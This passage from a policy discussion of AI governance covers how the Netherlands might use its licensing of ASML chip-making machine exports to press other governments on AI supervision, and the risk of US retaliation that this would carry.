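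A few smaller countries have more influence than their size suggests. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. The Netherlands signed both the Call for Control and the Paris Call, and its government already licenses ASML's exports. The government could in principle make sales depend on how a buyer's government supervises AI. So far it has used its licensing power mainly to restrict exports to China, under American pressure. Using that power against the United States would risk retaliation from an ally the Netherlands relies on for defence.
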